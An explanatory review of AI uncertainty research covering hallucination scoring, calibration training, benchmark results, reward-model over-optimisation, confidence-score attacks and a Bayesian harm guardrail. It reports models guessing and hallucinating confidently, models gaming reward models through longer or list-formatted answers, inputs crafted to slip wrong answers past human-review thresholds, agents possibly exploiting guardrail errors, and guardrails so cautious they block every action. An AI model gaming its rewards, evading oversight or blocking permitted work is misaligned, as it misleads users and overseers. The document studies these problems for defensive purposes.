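Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, explain such errors in two steps.

A pretrained model that has never seen someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. This is well calibrated, but whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and Vempala analysed this effect in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays a model has to produce will be ones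 it has never seen. A calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Such errors are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. To explain why later training has not produced this restraint, they examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a model grades answers on a scale, could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a false statement.

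Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 8 more right and 32 wrong, and scores about 68. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and take away t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. To demand 75% confidence, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% sure can then expect

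0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

points from answering, so it should decline. At 80% it can expect 0.2 points and should answer. In the earlier example, the guessing model's score falls to 68 − 3 × 32 = −28, while the cautious model keeps its 60.

Kalai and colleagues want the leading tests to adopt this scoring, because they think a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence. They also want the tests to state the confidence target, so that the same model can do well at any target by adjusting how often it answers. A tester can then repeat the questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90% and check whether the model declines more often as the target rises. This avoids asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which can sound odd in conversation.

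The arithmetic is sound, and it doesn't depend on how the model works. It is less certain how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from these tests, because the paper shows that the tests reward guessing but does not measure how strongly developers train models to score well on them.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An experiment by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gives more direct evidence. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q as well, and changed the reward to

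c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.40.

An answer with probability p of being correct earns p² on average when the model states p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss would remove this property, because an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

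The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Correct, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
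|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because the model was right more often. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. Calibration got worse on the other questions, where accuracy barely changed. This supports the claim that rewarding only correct answers encourages overconfidence.

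The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the error was still 0.21. A stated confidence of 90% could badly mislead a user whose question is unlike those in training.

### Consistent answers and true answers

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022. They trained a model to predict whether it could answer trivia questions correctly, then tested its predictions on arithmetic and programming. The predictions still helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated.

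In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) investigated what a model learns from such training. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, a prediction read directly from the model's internal state had a correlation of 0.73.

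They then compared the trained predictions with a second quantity, consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favors. Its accuracy is 97% if the favored option is correct and 1% if it is wrong.

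On medical topics left out of the training, one model's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the correlation between predictions and accuracy was 0.99. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency.

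The models apparently learned how well they did on particular kinds of questions, which helps only with similar questions. They also seem to have learned how strongly they favored one answer, which works on any topic but misses the errors a model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because training text contains falsehoods and a model can learn them as firmly as truths.

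If so, calibration training provides much the same information as semantic entropy on unfamiliar topics, with less computation per question. Neither would detect a misconception the model has learned, so the software would have to check the answer against an outside source. Yax and colleagues tested only models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may do better.

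### How the newest models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test whether models decline to answer when they should. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, this 1-point penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

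In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on the AA-Omniscience test, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an update that drops questions that had become too easy, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and, given its score, about 12% incorrectly.

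The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For Fable 5.2, the published scores imply a rate of more than 50%.

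The table compares four of these models when wrong answers are penalized more heavily. The last two columns and some of the percentages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | With a 3-point penalty | With a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 43 | 13 |
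| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly best for someone who can tolerate a few errors. With a 3-point penalty per error, it ties with the two Gemini models. With a 9-point penalty, equivalent to requiring 90% confidence, Argon is best. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if its instructions stated the heavier penalty, which is the behavior Kalai and colleagues want to test.

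A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate can depend on how much a model reasons. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high reasoning.

Newer models do not always guess less. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a blog post, quoted rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 from the earlier version of the test. OpenAI's rate has since fallen to 50% with GPT-6 Astra, while the rate for Anthropic's Opus series has risen to 50%. Because the questions changed between versions, only OpenAI's large fall is likely to mean much.

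The benchmark measures whether a model declines to answer when it should, but not whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It also tests recall, and a model with a search engine could look up many of the answers. Kalai and colleagues note, however, that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Artificial Analysis (2026) has followed their proposal, or at least done something similar. Its main ranking of models gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucination. Even this small weight can matter because the top models' scores are close. If this part of the score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the gap between Carbon's and Opus 5.5's rates is worth about 2 points. Carbon took first place in October 2026 with 59 points to Opus 5.5's 58. A modest weight in a ranking that developers care about may therefore do more to reduce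 hallucination than Kalai and colleagues expected from separate hallucination tests.

### Agents and irreversible actions

An agent is a model that carries out a task by running programs, editing files or sending messages, often over many steps. If a task takes 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error ruins the result, the agent succeeds only 37% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Showing this per-step reliability directly, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,000 steps without an error.

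This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that test their work and correct their mistakes. It can also be too optimistic, because errors are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record may then update it correctly and be rightly confident in each later step. Its confidence in the separate steps is then a poor guide to whether the whole task succeeded. KnowNo handled this by calibrating on complete tasks, but that requires similar tasks with known solutions, which a general-purpose agent often won't have.

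Current agents fail often enough for this to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 64% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex work on a computer's command line, so a user would need to know which 36% had failed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

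Many tests still don't reward an agent for admitting failure. SWE-bench, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know", runs automatic checks on an agent's repair to a program. An agent that submits a broken repair scores the same as one that reports it could not find a solution. Some newer tests are stricter about errors. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. But this doesn't measure whether the agent was unsure when it made the error.

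How much confidence an agent needs depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose we rate the harm of interrupting a person to ask as 1, and the harm of deleting the wrong folder as 1,000 if the files are lost for good but only 10 if a backup exists. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.1% if there is no backup, but only when it exceeds 10% if there is one.

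A model whose stated confidence is off by a few percentage points can still be useful with the 10% threshold, but not with the 0.1% one. Backups are therefore likely to improve safety more than better calibration would. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, a developer can require a person's approval however confident the agent is.

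## Learned reward models: when optimisation seeks out the errors in an estimate

A developer can have a language model write 100 answers and show the one with the highest score, or train the model to write answers that score highly. The scores usually come from a reward model, a neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses one because people can't read every answer the language model writes during training. But reward models make mistakes, and choosing or training for high scores tends to favour answers whose scores are too high. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

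To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. Under the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Developers can test the reward model on pairs they left out of training, but those pairs contain ordinary answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the scores must also be reliable for the answers that optimisation will seek out.

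### Why the highest score is usually too high

If equally good answers are scored with independent Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the top answer scores highest only because of its error. The table shows how far its score exceeds its true quality on average, and how well a safety margin of 2 standard deviations works.

| Answers | Average error of the winner | Chance that a margin of 2 is enough | Margin needed for a 97.7% chance |
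|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 79% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | practically 0% | 4.6 |

A margin that is large enough for one answer is therefore too small for the best of 100. Subtracting the same margin from every score does not change which answer scores highest, so a margin can improve the choice only if it is larger for less certain answers.

Errors like these make the top score misleading without making it harmful to sample more answers. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, about half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average reflects true quality, and the best of 10,000 is still better on average than the best of 100. Sampling more does harm when the largest errors occur in rare answers. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets an enormous score, a sample of 10 will include such an answer about 1% of the time, and a sample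 of 1,000 will include one 63% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how bad this can get. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the language model's ordinary answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the expected loss from showing the highest-scoring of N answers, compared with showing a good one, is at most

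C/N + ε√N

where C is larger when good answers are rarer. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because an answer that appears once in N times can have an error of ε√N without raising the typical error above ε. If C is 50 and ε is 0.01, the sum is 0.60 for 100 answers, 0.37 for 1,000 and about 1 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow in this way.

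### Pessimism when the data are fixed

The usual remedy, which researchers call pessimism, is to rank options by a lower confidence bound. SafeOpt used such bounds to keep trials safe, but here they protect against choosing an option that looks good only because the system has little data on it.

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of past decisions and cannot try new actions. A system that can experiment may reasonably be optimistic, since trying an overrated action reveals the mistake. With fixed data, nothing corrects the error before the system acts on it.

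A short proof shows what pessimism achieves. Let v̂(a) be the estimated value of option a, and let its true value v(a) lie within b(a) of the estimate. The system picks the option â with the highest v̂ − b. If a* is the best option, then

v(â) ≥ v̂(â) − b(â) ≥ v̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ v(a*) − 2b(a*)

The loss is at most twice b(a*), the uncertainty about the best option, however uncertain the other estimates are. If the system instead chooses the highest estimate, the loss can be as large as b(a*) plus the uncertainty about the chosen option. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a similar result for sequences of decisions. The proof requires the bounds to hold for all options at once, so b has to allow for the number of options, as the margins in the table above do.

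Overestimates can accumulate over a sequence of decisions. A common method, Q-learning, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. If ten next actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 1.5 too high on average. Over ten steps the excess could reach 15. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version of this training in which the system learns lower bounds on the values.

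These bounds can be too low, which makes the system pass up good actions. Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this problem in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by using several steps of recorded experience at a time. Their method consistently outperformed single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks, and they prove that it does at least as well as the behavior that produced the data.

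### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model gives one number with no measure of uncertainty, so researchers have tried estimating the uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented answers.

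| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fools one member | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Fools all members | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The two cautious rules rank the first two answers correctly, but the mean ranks them in the wrong order. All three rules rank the worst answer highest, because all five members score it too high.

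Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E averages over the possible scores r, and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the last column of the table corresponds to β = 1. But for the answer that fools one member, the full formula gives 1.2, while the variance rule gives −2.5. The variance rule can rate an answer below every member's score just because one member gave it a very high score.

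Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they could judge huge numbers of answers cheaply. They trained much smaller reward models on its preference labels, in ensembles of five that differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment they reversed 25% of the labels, since human judges often disagree at about that rate.

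The researchers then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest combined score. Compared with a single small reward model, ensembles improved the large model's rating of the chosen answers by up to about 75% with noisy preferences and up to about 30% without noise. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but using the mean did when the preferences were noisy.

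Ensembles did less well in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and this penalty grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the original model. Without it, the model over-optimised somewhat even under the cautious rules. Giving the penalty a small weight of 0.01 stopped this without making the answers noticeably worse. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the answers considerably worse.

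### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles trained on real human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each model into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, when two of them from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

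In one task, a language model summarised online posts, and each summary chosen using reward models was judged against one from the original model. With the largest reward models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. Using different pretraining runs helps, but each run takes a lot of compute. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when Google's PaLM 2 was the judge, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

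Some faults remained even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries of the posts doubled in length. Models rewarded for factual accuracy instead wrote short summaries that left out numbers, which avoids errors by saying less. Every member of the ensemble scored these outputs highly, so disagreement between members could not be used to detect the faults.

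The two studies' results probably differ partly because they measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues defined quality by a neural network's scores. If that network rewarded length as much as the small reward models did, the experiment would not count this as an error. Using real human preferences leaves more room for errors that all reward models share.

Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers is then rated 3.5 points too high on average with one member, 2.7 with five and 2.5 with infinitely many. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for training, that as an ensemble grows, the language model approaches the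 one that is best by the members' shared, biased standard.

### Pessimism about unusual answers

Another approach is to distrust answers that the language model rarely writes. Huang and colleagues' algorithm draws an answer at random, favouring higher scores, but limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the model. Suppose the limit is a factor of 20 and the model writes a certain misleading answer once in 10,000 times. The algorithm returns that answer at most 0.2% of the time. If the answer has the highest possible score, picking the top-scoring of 10,000 samples returns it 63% of the time. The algorithm's guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows.

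The experiments modestly supported the pessimistic algorithm. With 8,192 sampled answers to school mathematics problems and a weak reward model, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave accuracy 5.6% below that of the language model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic algorithm was 0.9% above. With the largest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring answer improved accuracy by 13.1%, and the pessimistic algorithm improved it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks could be due to chance, and the comparison favored the pessimistic algorithm because the researchers used the degree of pessimism that worked best.

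Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this approach treats all unusual answers alike, including the good ones. They estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then penalise a new answer's score according to the network's prediction error. They trained the network only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table shows the accuracy of the answer selected from 512 candidates.

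| Question set | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model had reached 79.3% with fewer answers before declining, so the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the two harder sets, the reward model's scores were too misleading for a penalty to correct, and the best method ignored them and picked the most typical answer.

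In one example, the reward model ranked a long solution to a laundry problem first of 1,000, although it reached the wrong answer and didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made it look unusual. Such a penalty would also count against a correct answer in an unfamiliar style, and it would miss errors written in a familiar style.

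### Inputs altered to mislead the confidence score

The search for high scores causes reward hacking without anyone having to intend it. An attacker can also exploit a model's errors deliberately. The best-known attacks make tiny changes to an image so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attacker can instead leave every answer unchanged and alter only the model's confidence, lowering it for right answers and raising it for wrong ones.

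Researchers altered ImageNet photographs by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. One classifier still labelled 78% of the images correctly, but it was wrong on almost all of the fifth in which it was most confident. That attack required full access to the network. When the researchers lacked that access, they designed the changes on similar networks of their own. For another classifier, the error rate on images above the confidence threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 7% to 44%.

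A safeguard that relies on the confidence score can therefore fail in two ways. An attacker can raise the score for wrong answers, which gets them past a deferral rule without human review, or lower it for right answers, which can flood the reviewers with needless cases. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second attack with a hospital that has to order unnecessary tests. Monitoring the model's overall accuracy reveals neither attack, because the answers don't change.

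Researchers have tested several defences:

- **Ensembles** help but don't solve the problem. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, the average error rate of a five-member ensemble rose from 6% to 28% when the attacker used similar networks, and to 18% when the attacker used other designs.
- **Detectors** built for ordinary attacks often miss these. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, report that the accuracy of one detector fell from 98% to about 66% when the attack changed only the confidence.
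- **Recalibration** left significant weaknesses in the same study. One of the strongest methods moves low confidence scores upwards, on the assumption that attackers mostly lower them. This would be the wrong correction for a system that must hand over doubtful cases.
- **Adversarial training**, in which the network practises on altered images, has produced conflicting results. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave little protection. Ledda and colleagues argue from theory and from tests of 23 networks that it does help, partly because it makes a network less confident. In their simplified model, a network that should report 90% might report 74%, so an attacker has further to push it. The cost is poorer calibration on ordinary images.

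An operator can also have people check a random sample of accepted cases, since an attacker can't avoid this check by raising the system's confidence. In one of Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, an attack raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.7% to 8.3%. A reviewer who checked 50 accepted images at random would find at least one error about 29% of the time before the attack and 99% of the time during it. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer to get through would probably escape this check.

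## A proposed guardrail that acts on the most cautious plausible theory

A developer can't test an AI agent in every situation it will meet, and an agent that can move money or run programs on other people's computers may do serious damage with a single action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action just before the agent takes it. Software called a guardrail calculates an upper bound on the chance that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is above a set limit. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory of the world that is still plausible given the evidence.

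### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the known facts equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee goes by majority vote, it may approve a disastrous action because the correct member is outvoted. If it adopts the highest estimate of harm any member gives, its estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

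With no limit on membership, this committee would never approve anything, since someone can always invent a theory in which an action ends badly. The guardrail therefore gives each theory i a prior weight P(i) before seeing any data. The data D then raise or lower this to a posterior weight:

P(i | D) = P(i) · P(D | i) / Σ P(j) · P(D | j)

Here P(D | i) is the probability of the data under theory i, and the sum runs over all theories j. Suppose the guardrail has three theories and is considering one action:

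| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 90% | 0.0090 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, about 1.2%. With a 5% limit, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. A cautious guardrail also allows it if C no longer counts as plausible, because the highest remaining estimate is 2%. If C still counts, the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action.

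### Independent data

The simpler of the paper's two main results covers independent observations from one fixed source. If the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero, its posterior weight approaches 1 as data accumulate.

For each action, the guardrail finds the theory m with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its bound. Let h(i) be the chance of harm under theory i, and i\* the true theory. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

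P(i\* | D) · h(m) ≥ P(m | D) · h(m) ≥ P(i\* | D) · h(i\*)

The first step holds because no theory has more weight than the true one, and the second because m has the largest product. Dividing by P(i\* | D) gives h(m) ≥ h(i\*), so the bound is at least the true chance of harm.

In the table this rule picks C, which gives a bound of 90%. If C put the chance of harm at 10% instead, its product would be only 0.001, so the rule would pick B and the bound would be 2%, which is too low if C is true. The proof rules out such an underestimate once there are enough data for the true theory to overtake its rivals, but the designer can't tell from the proof when that has happened.

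### Dependent data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, since they depend on its earlier actions. For this case the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps:

h(i\*) ≤ max h(i), over all i in the plausible set

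Bengio and colleagues prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α < δ · P(i\*), where P(i\*) is the true theory's prior weight. The guarantee covers every action at every time, so the designer doesn't have to wait for enough data.

In the table, A is always in the set. B has 0.09 / 0.99 = 9.1% of the combined weight of A and B, and C has 1% of the total. A cut-off of α = 0.05 therefore keeps A and B and gives a bound of 2%. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps all three and raises the bound to 90%.

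The proof has to show that the true theory is unlikely to drop out of the set. Chance can favor a false theory for a while, but the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, 1 / P(i\* | D), does not rise on average. Suppose a coin is fair, but a rival theory gives heads a 90% chance. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's weight falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 and the reciprocal rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 0.833 and the reciprocal falls to 1.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

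A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Otherwise, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an investor could expect to profit by buying a share whose price behaved this way and selling it once it had risen twentyfold. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. A cut-off below that level has at least a 95% chance of always keeping the true theory in the set.

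### The cost of a small prior

Suppose A, B and C each have a prior weight of one-third. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. The designer can choose 0.016, which excludes C and gives a bound of 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so C stays in and the bound is 90%. This modest increase in confidence turns an action that looks fairly safe into one that the guardrail must block.

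With more theories, the cut-off has to be much lower. If a million theories start with equal weight, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00000005. Theorists often use a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. Under that prior, a true theory 100 bits long starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and a theory that described the real world would have to be far longer.

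Such a tiny prior is less of a problem if the theories predict different data. A false theory of the same length falls below the cut-off after about 105 observations that are each twice as likely under the true theory. But data can't remove a false theory that predicts the same observations as the true one. For example, a theory could copy the true one and add that a certain action will cause a disaster if the agent takes it after next Tuesday. If the addition takes 20 bits, this theory keeps about a millionth of the true theory's weight until Tuesday, far above the cut-off. Such a theory can be written for any action and any date, so a guardrail that met the guarantee with this prior could block every action.

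Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. Their theorem limits how often the guardrail underestimates harm, but not how much it overestimates harm. The proven version of SafeOpt could be overcautious in the same way.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list specifies which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each actual reward includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the guardrail starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories.

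If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at about the average reward of a typical machine's best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 choices and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and several limits on the chance of harm.

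With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Up to a point, the agent earned more when the guardrail rejected fewer actions, but with a limit of 10%, early explosions began to reduce its reward. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the cautious guardrail with a low α.

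The researchers also tried a guardrail that averaged the chance of harm over all the theories. It allowed no explosions when the limit was strict and many when the limit was loose. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like this one, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. Over 25 actions, a 10% risk per action gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, and even a 1% risk gives a 22% chance.

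The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. With larger values of α, the bound still held far more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because the guardrail overestimated the danger of fairly safe actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance. As with conformal prediction, the bound held well on average but failed in the cases that mattered most.

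The experiment doesn't show that the cautious bound is better than the average, but the test favored averaging. The researchers drew each hidden list from the same distribution that the guardrail used as its prior, so the average was right over many episodes. A cautious bound should help most when the prior is wrong, and they didn't test that.

### When no theory on the list is true

Both results assume that one theory on the list is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and two false theories, one giving heads a 60% chance and the other a 40% chance. The theories' weights never settle. A lead of 30 heads over tails is not unusual after 1,000 tosses, and it makes the first theory about 190,000 times as likely as the second. Later tosses can favor the second theory just as strongly. If only the second theory predicts harm from some action, the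 guardrail may drop that theory for long periods because of random variation.

The researchers note that, for independent data, the posterior weight can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations better than other theories and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

The posterior weights are also hard to calculate. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, but theories that cover everything an agent might affect are too large and too numerous for that. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for cautious theories. These networks could fail in unfamiliar situations, as approximate Bayesian networks did on unfamiliar images. A capable agent may also learn to propose actions whose danger the networks underestimate, much as a model trained for high scores learns to exploit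 a reward model's mistakes.

In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested addressing this problem partly by having the system estimate a confidence interval around each probability and reject questions on which its answer is unreliable. This helps only if the interval is wide where the network is wrong, which is doubtful for unfamiliar inputs.

### Harm that nobody records

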